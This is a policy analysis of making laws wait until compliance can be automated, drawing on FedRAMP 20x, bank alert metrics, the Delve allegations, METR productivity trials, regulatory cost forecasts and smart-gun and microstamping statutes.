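The largest official attempt to automate compliance checks is in cloud security. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) vets cloud services for US government agencies. Under its older process, providers wrote long descriptions of their security measures, and assessors reviewed them once a year. FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, replaces much of this with "Key Security Indicators", outcomes that software can check. Instead of describing how it protects logins, a provider might supply code that checks whether its settings require a second login step for every account.

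Teuscher's *Automating the RMF* (2025) describes the pilot from an industry participant's standpoint and stresses machine-readable evidence and continuous reporting. *FedRAMP 20X* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Telos, gives the target as automatic validation of at least 80% of the security requirements. Because this is a share of requirements rather than working time, the remaining fifth could easily take up most of the hours. The requirements that software can't check tend to be the ones that need judgement. The code also doesn't have to involve AI, so the programme is better evidence about automation in general than about language models.

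The first pilot asked providers to try automating the initial validation of all the indicators and to have an independent assessor check their approach. FedRAMP (2025) announced in August that 26 providers had taken part, more than its former approval board had processed in its last four years. However, the 26 were applications received. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that staff had finished reviewing only 13 of them when the pilot ended in September, and that a government shutdown then delayed the rest.

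The second pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and tested the approach at a higher security level. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions. It authorised the first group on 6 March and six more services by 27 April. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reports that seven products had full certificates at the new entry level as of 3 November. Perplexity, an AI search company, had the first full certificate at "Class C", roughly the old "moderate" level and the most common one. Another 26 products had pilot certificates, and nearly 100 had begun the process.

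Automated checks work well enough for a government to rely on them at more than one level of security, but people still do a good deal of the work. Providers had to involve their engineers heavily, because somebody must write each check and decide what counts as a failure. Independent assessors were still involved, but their job changed from going through controls one by one to judging whether the provider's checks were sound. FedRAMP found that reviews went faster when assessors read the code behind the checks themselves, though assessors were unsure how deep their testing should go. A check can run perfectly and still test the wrong thing. For example, it may confirm that a system keeps logs when nobody reads them, and only a person who asks whether anyone does will notice.

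The published results omit the numbers a certifying official would want most. FedRAMP concludes in its recap of the first pilot that the approach improves confidence and overall security, but it does not report how many faults the automated checks missed or how many false alarms they raised. In November, FedRAMP wrote that agencies already used the pilot products widely, but admitted in the same sentence that it lacked the data to show this.

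There is also no comparison group. When FedRAMP automated its checking, it also replaced a long catalogue of controls with a different set of indicators and dropped the rule that a provider needs a government agency as its sponsor. If approvals speed up, any of these changes could be the cause. A legislature that credited the whole gain to automation might conclude that it could automate the old catalogue just as easily.

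The participants were also not typical. The largest group in the first pilot was companies that sell compliance tools, which have the skill to automate their own compliance and a commercial reason to show it can be done. FedRAMP limited the second pilot to providers that had passed the first, AI products the government had prioritised, and a few critical services such as compliance tools. Even so, FedRAMP described the first pilot's submissions as ranging from very good to "terribly confusing". An ordinary firm with an old system and no spare engineers would probably do worse.

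### Alerts about money laundering

Banks have used software to look for money laundering for decades, so they are the obvious source for a long record of compliance tools in use. The software typically checks transactions against a set of rules or a statistical model and raises an alert when one looks unusual. An analyst investigates, then either closes the alert or reports the customer to the authorities.

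This arrangement gives a bank enough data to measure a tool's false alarms precisely, because an analyst looks at every alert, but almost no data on missed cases, because nobody looks at the transactions that the software passed.

Measures of alert quality can be badly misleading. Suppose a bank handles a million transactions a month, of which 100 are laundering. Its old software raises 10,000 alerts and catches 40 of the 100, and its new software raises 5,000 alerts and catches 30. Analysts have half as many alerts to read, and the share that turn out to be real rises from 0.4% to 0.6%. Every figure in the bank's monthly report on alert quality improves, but the number of missed cases grows from 60 to 70. The bank would see that it had reported ten fewer customers, but it could attribute that to there being fewer criminals.

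Checking a random sample of unflagged transactions would hardly help, because laundering, like dangerous models, is rare. On average, a sample of 10,000 would contain fewer than one of the 70 missed cases.

A bank can do better by running the two systems side by side for a while and investigating whatever either of them flags. If the old software catches 40 cases, the new software catches 30, and 12 of these are the same, the total is probably about 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The formula assumes that the two systems detect cases independently. If both tend to catch the same crude schemes, the overlap might be 24, and the estimate would fall to 50. If there were really 100 cases, the bank would believe it was catching most of them when it was catching less than half.

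Even when a case counts as caught, the analyst has reported only a suspicion, and the bank often never learns whether a crime took place. A new tool trained and judged on analysts' past decisions could copy their mistakes and still look accurate.

### The accusations against Delve

Errors can also stay hidden when a tool produces documents that few people read closely. In 2026 people publicly questioned whether this had happened at Delve, a start-up that sold automated help with security certification. Many businesses want their suppliers to have a "SOC 2" report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's security measures. Delve offered AI agents that would gather the evidence and write the reports in days instead of months. In January 2026 it claimed to have more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries.

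On 18 March an anonymous Substack writer who claimed to be a former client accused Delve of producing fraudulent audit reports. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, in the business magazine Inc., the writer alleged that Delve had invented evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, that it sent customers to auditors who approved reports without proper verification, and that its product used little AI. Corporate Compliance Insights reports the accusers' claim that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors.

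Delve disputes this. Two days after the post, it replied that compliance platforms commonly use a standard set of controls, so reports will naturally overlap. It said its templates were only starting points and customers were responsible for finalising their own materials. It also said customers could choose their own auditor or use one from a network of independent, accredited firms that other platforms also used. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that in a video on 3 April the founders called the accusations a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which one of the founders described as parting ways. In May, Kubinec's Fortune article *Greenboard raises $15.5 million to keep compliance from slowing down business*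 (2026) still described the matter as allegations.

Nearly identical reports could come from honest firms that adopt the same standard controls, or from somebody who copied one report hundreds of times. The two cases differ in whether a report's conclusions change when the facts change. An inspector could test this by switching off a security measure at one customer and checking whether the next report mentions it. The test works on any compliance tool, including one whose maker is honest.

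One client, the dictation company Wispr Flow, announced an internal audit the day after the post and said that it had found gaps between its policies and its practice. The gaps show how little a certificate on file reveals about a firm's actual security. They don't establish that Delve fabricated anything, since an audit of almost any young company would find some. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the legal exposure. An approved-tool safe harbour would move some of that risk from the firms to the people their products harm.

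Independent auditors are the usual safeguard, but they face commercial pressure too. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* reports accountants' warnings that a push for high volumes may reduce quality and objectivity. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has since advised peer reviewers, who check other accounting firms' work, to look for risks in SOC 2 engagements. A legislature that relies on a human signer to catch a tool's mistakes would want to know how long the signer spends on each report.

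### Feeling faster and being faster

When vendors can't supply error rates, they often supply testimonials. But a trial by METR, the group behind the time-horizon measure, suggests that a tool's users can be wrong even about their own speed.

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 real tasks from their own projects, and randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them about 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

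The slowdown result is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The finding that developers misjudged the tools' effect is more likely to still hold. They were experts in their own projects and had no product to sell, yet they thought the tools sped them up when the tools slowed them down. A compliance officer who feels that a tool saves half the day might be mistaken in the same way, particularly if the time goes into small corrections that nobody records.

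From August 2025, METR tried to update the result with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither estimate rules out a slowdown.

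METR considers these figures unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because pay had been cut from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. METR believes the developers were probably faster with AI than it estimated.

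METR's developers held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the trial understated the benefit. A vendor's pilot more likely overstates it, because firms usually try a compliance tool first on their tidiest records and simplest filings. An official who knows only that "selection effects" were present cannot tell whether to adjust the figure up or down.

Survey results depend on the question too. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, asking how much more value they created with AI as well as how much faster they worked. The two can differ when AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a firm that can produce a hundred pages of risk assessment in an afternoon may well do so when ten would be enough. It would report a large gain in speed per page, but the extra pages would add little value and give the regulator more to read.

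Self-reports also tend to leave out other people's work, such as the human review in the *Governance-as-Code* audit. Greenboard, the company in Kubinec's article, has more than 500 financial institutions as customers, and its chief executive says that AI handles routine tasks while human experts oversee the output. That design is sensible for a bank, but the customer count is therefore evidence that people and software can do the work together, and doesn't show what would happen without the experts.

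### A sound field trial

A good trial would compare the tool with what firms do now. Without that comparison, a 5% miss rate could be much better or much worse than current practice. FedRAMP would be a convenient place to run a trial, since nearly 100 products are already in the queue. The trial could enrol products in the order they applied, so that neither vendors nor officials could pick the easy ones. Each product would be assessed twice, once by the automated checks alone and once by human assessors who hadn't seen the automated results.

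A third team would investigate any disagreement between the two methods. Both methods could also miss the same fault, so the trial would need some faults that are known to exist. Outside engineers could copy each provider's system and plant faults in some of the copies, such as an administrator's account without a second login step or a log that has silently stopped recording. The copies without planted faults would show how often each method raises a false alarm.

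Planting five faults in each of 100 products would give 500 cases. If human assessors miss 10% of faults and the tool misses 5%, a trial needs roughly 435 independent cases per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so 500 would be about the right size. Faults in the same product are related, which raises the number needed somewhat, but both methods face the same faults, which lowers it somewhat. Such a tool would miss half as many faults as the assessors but still fail the 1% limit in the sample trigger clause. A legislature therefore has to decide whether it wants a tool that is better than current practice or one that meets a fixed limit.

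Everyone involved would log their hours, including the engineers who write and repair the checks and the staff who answer an assessor's questions. An independent team should do the timing where possible, because the developers in METR's study badly misjudged their own speed. Converting the hours to money is a separate calculation.

Some duties produce too few cases for this design. A developer may go years without a critical safety incident of the kind California's SB 53 covers. METR lists a useful alternative, in which every participant works on the same fixed tasks with or without AI. Firms could receive identical invented incidents hidden in realistic logs, and the trial would measure whether their staff noticed the incidents and reported them correctly. Participants would know it was an exercise, so both groups would probably perform better than they would in practice.

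Compliance trials have an advantage over METR's because the law fixes the tasks, so a firm can't hold back filings it would rather not do by hand. It can still refuse to join or insist on keeping a tool it already likes. A regulator could reduce that problem by giving every firm the tool eventually and randomizing only the order in which they receive it, with those still waiting as the comparison group.

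The trial should also continue after the first verdict. Inspectors could return after a year to check a random sample of the systems that passed, not only those that have since had a breach, because many faults never cause a breach that anyone notices. The results should include firms that stopped using the tool partway through, since a tool that half the firms abandon has not automated compliance for those firms, however accurate it was for the others.

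## Measuring what compliance costs

A trial that logs everybody's hours shows how much work a tool saves. An official deciding whether a law should take effect must also convert those hours into money, add the costs that timesheets don't record, and compare the total with a limit in the statute. Governments have estimated the cost of regulations for decades, and their estimates are often off by more than a quarter.

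### The P and Q diagram

O'Keefe and Frazier explain the automatability trigger with a diagram. A curve shows the cost of reaching each level of safety, and it falls as AI improves. The legislature chooses a level of safety, Q, and a maximum cost, P. The law takes effect once the cost of reaching Q drops below P, so they conclude that regulated firms will always have compliance costs below P.

The diagram has one curve, but every firm has its own cost of reaching Q. Suppose P is $50,000, and complying costs $20,000 for a firm with tidy records and $90,000 for a firm with messy ones. Whether the law takes effect depends on which firm's cost the statute uses. Costs can also rise after the secretary makes the finding, because the $10,000 condition in the sample clause has to hold only at that time. A vendor could charge a low price until then and raise it once firms had to buy.

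The comparison works only if Q stays the same. If an automated evaluation is cheaper than an expert one but gives less assurance, the cost of Q has not fallen. Also, few firms do the work a law requires until it takes effect, so before then the official has few real bills to inspect and has to compare P with a forecast.

### What the price of a tool leaves out

A price is easy to observe, but it covers only part of what a firm spends. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) adapts a list of the costs of environmental rules and notes which ones American agencies usually included in their forecasts. The table shows some of these costs.

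| Cost | Included in official forecasts? |
|---|---|
| Equipment and running costs | Yes |
| Legal and other transaction costs | Sometimes |
| Waiting time | Sometimes |
| Government monitoring and enforcement | Rarely |
| Managers' attention | No |
| Disrupted production | No |
| Discouraged investment and slower innovation | No |

A firm that buys a compliance tool first has to supply it with information. Marino and Lane expect that an automated checker for the EU AI Act would need details on everything from a system's training data to its intended use, and that firms would have to repeat this process for every other AI law that applies to them. Staff then have to read the tool's output and correct its mistakes.

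Some mistakes will get through and expose the firm to penalties. A 0.5% chance of a $2 million fine has an expected cost of $10,000, the same as one evaluation costs under the sample clause. At those odds, 199 firms in 200 would not be fined, so a survey of a few dozen firms would probably miss this cost.

The value of the work that staff would otherwise have done is even harder to observe. O'Keefe and Frazier think this opportunity cost may exceed the direct costs over time, because lost growth compounds.

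### A $10,000 tool and ten expert reviews

Compliance can cost well over the price of the evaluations. Suppose 200 firms each submit five versions of a harmless model in a year, which makes 1,000 evaluations at $10,000 each. The tool has the highest false positive rate the clause allows, 1%, so it wrongly flags ten versions, and experts review each one for an assumed $250,000. Each evaluation also takes 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour. The reviews and staff time add $6.5 million to the $10 million price of the evaluations.

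| Cost | Calculation | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 5 × $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Staff time | 5 × 40 × $100 | $20,000 |
| Expert review | 10 × $250,000 ÷ 200 | $12,500 |
| Total | | $82,500 |

Having experts evaluate all five versions would cost each firm $1.25 million, so the tool cuts the average cost by more than 90%. But the average is still over eight times the price in the statute, and hardly any firm pays the average amount. If the flags fall on ten different firms, those firms pay $320,000 each and the other 190 pay $70,000 each. Versions of one model resemble each other, so the flags could also fall on all five versions from two firms, which would then pay $1.32 million each, more than the $1.25 million they would have paid without the tool.

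If P were $100,000 per firm, the law would take effect in this example. If the experts charged $1 million, as O'Keefe supposed they might, the average would rise to $120,000 and the law would not yet take effect, even though the tool would work as well and cost the same as before.

### The estimates for the EU AI Act

Estimates for an actual AI law vary even more. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated a theoretical maximum cost of about €10,000 for a company providing a high-risk system, if the company already followed standard business procedures. Some systems would need another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Marino and Lane cite a 2024 estimate by Koh and colleagues of up to €400,000 for some types of system, 40 times the Commission's maximum.

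The European Commission returned to compliance costs in November 2025, when it proposed to simplify the Act. Officials wrote in the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that there were "no reliable calculations" of these costs because most of the rules did not yet apply. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the Commission said several of its original estimates could be too low. She also notes that the Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment for the proposal.

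The Commission surveyed companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early and received 44 responses. It asked how much more the high-risk rules would cost without official technical standards. Of those who answered, 20% expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. From this the Commission estimated an average increase of 34%, or €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU.

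The 34% can be reproduced by taking the midpoint of each band, counting "over 80%" as 80%, and treating the companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Without those companies, the average is about 57%. The published percentages fit only if 15 or 30 companies answered the question.

Another of the Commission's estimates depends on a single assumption. The first estimate did not cover the duty to train staff in AI, because the European Parliament and member states added it later. The Commission assumed that this duty cost the average company €1,000 a year and multiplied that by the roughly 222,750 companies with ten or more employees that use AI. The result, about €223 million a year, is the largest saving in the proposal. In the survey, 36% of respondents put the cost at up to €10,000 a year and 17% at between €10,000 and €50,000. The Commission had good reasons to choose a lower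 figure, since the survey included too many large companies and many firms would train their staff anyway. But nobody measured the €1,000, and the estimated saving would double if it were €2,000.

### How forecasts compare with actual costs

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later cost figures for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 25% of the later figure or if that figure fell within the forecast's own margin of error.

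New technology is part of the reason compliance costs are overestimated. In the 1970s, American officials expected that a limit on a toxic chemical in beef would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers found ways to reduce the contamination, and only three cows had to be destroyed. Industry forecasts of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton cost about $150.

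Harrington and colleagues also point out that delay can lower costs. While American officials spent two years preparing a rule on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, companies worked hard to find substitutes. If the rule had come immediately, it might have cost nearly as much as forecast. This is good evidence for the trigger's premise that waiting makes compliance cheaper. However, those companies were working on substitutes because they expected a rule soon. A law that may never take effect gives firms less reason to look for cheaper methods, although it does give software companies a market to aim for.

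Low spending can also mean that firms are not complying. After a 1976 rule on coke ovens, industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. An official who looked only at spending could conclude that a duty had become cheap when firms were neglecting it.

Even the later figures are estimates, because measuring what a rule cost requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. A developer that would have tested its models anyway should count only the extra testing as compliance, but outsiders don't know what it would have done, and the developer itself may not be sure.

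Later reviews found less bias but a lot of inaccuracy. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviewed ten surveys and found that forecasts exceeded actual costs more often than not in each. He argues that this does not prove bias. Suppose officials forecast a cost of $100 and the actual cost is equally likely to be $50 or $150. The forecast is right on average, but the ratio of forecast to actual cost averages 1.33. When Simpson tested 18 pairs of forecast and actual costs with a method that avoids this problem, he could not rule out that the forecasts were unbiased. He also cites a 2005 review by the White House budget office, in which forecasts were too high for 16 rules, too low for 12 and roughly accurate for 12.

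Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reports a slight tendency to overestimate costs across 34 comparisons. One exception shows the risk of tying a law to the arrival of a technology. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required fuel companies to use more biofuel, and the credits they could buy to comply cost up to 1,400% more than the agency had estimated. Researchers who studied this partly blamed the agency for not considering that the advanced biofuel industry might develop late.

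*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examines 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in a substantially different way than the agency had expected. Only a few of the studies provided useful evidence on a rule's total cost, mostly because data were missing. Fraas and colleagues therefore advise agencies to plan, when they adopt a rule, how they will measure its costs.

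With errors of this size, an estimate just below P would be weak grounds for a finding. If P is $100,000 and an estimate of $80,000 turns out to be 20% too low, the actual cost is exactly P. To guard against this, a statute could require the estimate to be well below P, perhaps half of it.

### From faster tasks to cheaper compliance

A forecast can also go wrong if it assumes that a firm saves as much overall as it does on the task that speeds up most. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more code changes, but they worked on 50% more projects and released only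 30% more finished versions.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps people still do, such as reviewing code before it goes into the product. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this human effort, so even unlimited automation of the early steps would produce a limited gain. They caution that software may not be typical of other work, and their study is not a randomised trial.

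Suppose a compliance report takes 100 hours, with 30 spent on drafting and 70 on gathering facts, checking them and getting approval. If AI makes drafting 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase), the firm saves about 19 hours. If staff need eight more hours to check the AI's draft, the saving falls to about 11. A vendor could truthfully advertise that drafting takes almost two-thirds less time, while the firm's cost falls by only about a tenth.

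### When automation pays, and for whom

A task that AI can do may still be cheaper to leave to people. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this for computer vision, or AI that interprets images. For each task, they compared the cost of building and running a sufficiently accurate system with the wages it would save. At the costs of the time, automation would have saved money on tasks that accounted for only about 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks.

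*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) gives newer cost estimates for more than 420 tasks. The cost depends on how many separate things the system has to recognise and how many categories it has to tell apart. A system that identifies animals for a zoologist has one thing to recognise, the species, but may need to distinguish 500 of them. ChatGPT produced the first draft of these figures. Like the earlier study, the paper covers computer vision, so its numbers do not carry over to language models. A firm usually rents a language model instead of building one, so it spends much of the money on connecting the model to its records and checking the model's work.

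The method carries over, and it shows why firm size matters. Suppose a small firm spends 200 hours a year on a duty at $100 an hour, or $20,000 a year. Connecting a tool to its records costs $60,000, spread over three years. The tool costs another $3,000 a year and checking costs $4,000, so automation would cost $27,000 a year, which is $7,000 more than doing the work by hand. A firm with ten times as much of the same work spends $200,000 a year by hand. If its connection cost is the same and its other costs are ten times as high, automation costs $90,000 a year and saves more than half.

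If the official averaged the two firms' costs, compliance would seem to have become much cheaper, although the small firm had gained nothing. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a legislature could subsidise the tool for smaller developers. In this example, subsidising the tool's fee would not be enough, because the small firm would still pay $24,000 even if the tool were free. The subsidy would have to cover the connection cost, or vendors would have to make connecting much cheaper.

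### Reasons to misreport costs

The official would have to get many of these figures from the firms. Under a trigger, a firm that opposes the law has a strong reason to exaggerate, since a high enough estimate would keep the whole law from taking effect. Simpson describes a 1997 study by Hart Hodges of 12 regulations, in which industry forecasts were too high for all 12 and more than double the actual cost for 11. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a submission to the White House budget office, lists the same incentive and adds that cost data are often confidential, so nobody can verify them.

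Other firms may want to understate the cost. Harrington and colleagues mention the theory that companies sometimes welcome regulation because it hurts their rivals more. They suggest du Pont as a possible example, since it held patents on substitutes for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A large AI developer with its own compliance department could gain from a law that burdened its smaller competitors, and a vendor gains from any law that requires its product. So an official can't correct for bias by taking a fixed percentage off every figure.

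Morgenstern notes that markets for pollution permits avoid some of this trouble because their prices are public. Compliance tools have prices too, but staff hours do not. To measure those hours, a legislature could have the official pay a dozen firms just above the law's threshold to carry out the duty for six months before making any finding. Outside accountants would record the invoices, the hours and the experts' fees, and the statute would specify which of these count towards P. Six months would be too short to reveal rare penalties or lost growth, so the legislature would have to set P low enough to allow for them.

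## Laws that waited for an official finding about a technology

Legislatures have made laws wait for an event before. On the podcast, Frazier gave the example of privacy rules that start only once a new agency has hired its staff, which anyone can check from the payroll. Deciding whether a technology works, or whether its price is reasonable, takes more judgement. New Jersey and California made gun laws depend on findings of this kind, and the European Commission proposed something similar for the EU AI Act. None of these laws involved AI compliance tools, but the officials had much the same job as the secretary in O'Keefe and Frazier's sample clause.

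### New Jersey's smart-gun law

A smart gun, or "personalized handgun", is a pistol that only its owner or another approved person can fire. It might identify them by grip, fingerprint or radio signal. In 2002 New Jersey passed a law to encourage companies to develop such guns. According to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide*, once smart guns became available, dealers in the state would have 30 months to stop selling any other kind of handgun.

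*Reports as to availability of personalized handguns* (2017), in the New Jersey Revised Statutes, required the state's attorney general to decide when personalized handguns had become available, and to report to the governor and the legislature every six months until then. To meet the definition of available, only one manufacturer had to deliver one production model to one dealer, in New Jersey or any other state. A prototype didn't count. The attorney general could consult outside experts but didn't have to.

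The requirements for counting as a smart gun were much stricter. The gun's technology had to ensure that it "may only be fired by an authorized or recognized user", and the technology could not be easy to deactivate. The attorney general also had to determine, "through testing or other reasonable means", that the gun met the reliability standards its maker applied to ordinary handguns, or the industry's standards if the maker had none. The legislature compared smart guns with existing products instead of setting a maximum failure rate.

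In 2014 two shops, one in California and one in Maryland, announced that they would stock the iP1, a pistol by the German company Armatix that fires only when a matching wristwatch is within ten inches. A delivery to either shop could have started the 30-month period in New Jersey's law. Gun owners who saw the law as an attack on their rights flooded both shops with angry calls and messages, and the Maryland shop's co-owner said he had received death threats. Both shops dropped the plan.

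That November the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General (2014), in its *Attorney General's Report to the Governor and the Legislature*, found that the iP1 was not a smart gun under the law. Anyone who held the pistol within ten inches of the watch could fire it, including someone who had grabbed the gun in a struggle or stolen the watch. Officials had met a representative of Armatix, but they based the finding on the pistol's design, not on any test. Because the design was enough to rule the gun out, the office did not consider whether it was reliable. The office knew of no other gun on sale that might qualify.

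The word "only" decided the case because it allows no errors. Researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology had a prototype that recognised its user more than 99% of the time, according to WHYY's *A Jersey mystery*. Even if they had turned it into a product, an attorney general who read the definition this strictly might have rejected it too. The sample AI clause avoids this problem by allowing a 1% rate for each kind of error.

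New Jersey replaced its smart-gun mandate in 2019. According to Giffords, a gun-control organisation, the old law had been in effect since 2003, but the state never implemented it because no gun on sale met the definition. Under the new law, a state commission sets performance standards and keeps a list of approved smart guns, based on tests by an independent laboratory or the state police. The new standard is easier to meet, since a gun need only be "reasonably resistant" to being fired by anyone other than its authorised user. The first approval also has a much smaller effect than it would have had under the old law. Dealers then have 60 days to offer at least one approved smart gun for sale, but they may go on selling ordinary handguns.

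### Microstamping

Microstamping is a way to trace a gun from the cartridge cases it leaves behind. A laser engraves a tiny code on the tip of the firing pin, which stamps the code into the case when the gun fires. Police who find the case could look up the gun without recovering it.

California's SB 452, signed in September 2023, requires the state's Department of Justice to make two findings before dealers have to sell only microstamping pistols. The first is that the technology is viable, and the second concerns price and availability. Between them comes a series of steps, which the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* sets out:

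- By 1 September 2025, publish performance standards for the engraved components.
- By 1 January 2026, start accepting licence applications from companies that make them.
- By 1 July 2026, give grants or contracts to at least one licensed company, so that it can offer components at a reasonable cost.
- By 1 July 2027, determine whether components are available at "commercially reasonable prices" and whether buyers can readily find microstamping guns.

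The duty applies to semiautomatic pistols made or delivered to dealers from 1 January 2028, but only if the department makes both findings.

The department made the first finding on 18 July 2025. *California finds microstamping viable*, from the gun-control site The Smoking Gun, quotes the department's conclusion that engraved pins can leave a legible code "with regularity, including after sustained or repeat firing". Part of the evidence was a 2012 study whose authors included the technology's inventors. They could read the code on 98.1% of the cases from one pistol model, 94.2% from a second and 73.7% from a third. The failure rate was nearly twice what the sample AI clause would allow for the first model, and 26 times that limit for the third. SB 452 contains no such limit, so the department could call the technology viable without deciding whether one unreadable case in four was acceptable.

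New Jersey had reached the same conclusion a year earlier under a separate law. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Microstamping Viability Report* (2024) describes the test. The office publicly asked for guns to test, and only TACLABS, a company whose president is one of the inventors of microstamping, replied. It lent the state one pistol. On 23 August 2023, a day after the attorney general issued the performance standards, a state armourer fired 50 rounds and an examiner looked at ten of the cartridge cases.

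The firing pin had eight letters, numbers or symbols at its centre, in two rows of four, and a geometric pattern around the edge that encoded the same characters. The complete pattern appeared on eight cases, and the examiner estimated that 50% and 80% of it appeared on the other two. He made these estimates by eye, and a colleague checked them, because the examiners did not have the inventor's decoding software at the range. The state concluded that every case carried information that could link it to the gun.

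Ten successes out of ten show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26%, by the reasoning behind the 299-case rule, and only for one pistol. The result also depends on whether a partial mark counts as a success. Pew Pew Tactical's *Federal Review Finds Microstamping Technology Isn't Reliable* reports that only one of the ten cases showed the complete set of characters and calls this a 90% failure rate. The gun site wrongly says the test involved ten handguns, but the two ways of counting do give different results. The attorney general's standards called for a mark that police could "readily" associate with the gun and did not specify how much of it had to be legible.

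### What NIST told Congress

In February 2026 Brian Babin, the chairman of the House science committee, asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to assess microstamping. NIST replied on 12 August in a seven-page letter. Publications for gun owners quote it at length, and CAT Outdoors' *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol* gives the fullest account.

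NIST had never studied microstamping itself, so it reviewed existing research, including the studies from California and New Jersey. Its main conclusion was that "there is significant disagreement regarding the viability of this technology". Some researchers had read codes after as many as 2,500 rounds, but the results varied with the gun, the shape of the firing pin and the ammunition. Gunpowder residue can fill the engraving and hide the code. Nobody had run a large, independent study in which examiners worked blind, and most existing tests used a few observers and one manufacturer's stamps. According to NIST, these limits prevent reliable estimates of the error rate in real use.

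Pew Pew Tactical reports that NIST found the technology unable to produce repeatable, legible codes. But the sentences it quotes from the letter only describe disagreement and list concerns. An official who relied on news coverage of the letter could easily mistake an unknown error rate for a high one.

NIST also described how easily an owner could defeat microstamping. NRA-ILA's *Commerce Dept. Explains Why Unconstitutional Microstamping is Also Ineffective* (2026) quotes the agency as noting that a sharpening stone, a hammer or a small file can remove the code, and that the gun still works afterwards. Firing pins are replaceable, so an owner can also fit an unmarked one. NRA-ILA is the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association and opposes the mandate, but the quoted wording is NIST's.

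The two governments disagree less than it seems, because they were answering different questions. SB 452 required the department to determine whether the components leave marks on cartridge cases. Babin asked NIST about the technology's capabilities and limitations, including what happens when a criminal owns the gun. California could be right that the marks are usually legible, and NIST could be right that nobody has shown how often they would help solve a crime. A statute that made an AI law wait until a tool was "viable" would leave the same gap. The official could truthfully certify that the tool classifies models correctly when their developers cooperate, even though the developers the law is meant to address may not cooperate.

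California's second finding will depend on price. One of the inventors expects microstamping to add $3 to $10 to the cost of a mass-produced gun, while industry representatives expect price rises of more than $200. Under SB 452, licensed companies should already be selling components by the time the department has to decide, so it can look at real prices rather than forecasts. Those prices may be lower than the market would set, however, because the state will have paid some of the companies to offer them.

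### The EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI

The European case concerns technical standards rather than a device. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to standalone systems, such as software for hiring or exam marking, and a year later to systems embedded in products. Companies expected to show compliance by following harmonised standards, detailed specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, but the standards were late.

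In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, that the duties should wait until it had confirmed that standards or other compliance support were available. They would apply to standalone systems six months after that confirmation and to embedded ones 12 months after it. Even if the Commission had confirmed nothing, the duties would apply to standalone systems from 2 December 2027 at the latest and to embedded ones from 2 August 2028.

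The table shows the main positions on timing that Niestadt records in her briefing for the European Parliament.

| Body | Preferred start |
|---|---|
| European Commission | After confirmation that support is available, with backstop dates |
| Council (member states) | Fixed dates |
| Parliament's two lead committees | Fixed dates |
| CCIA Europe (large technology companies) | Fixed dates |
| SMEunited (small firms) | Linked to standards and official guidance |
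| European Economic and Social Committee | Linked to standards |
| Connect Europe and GSMA (telecoms) | One year after the standards are in place |

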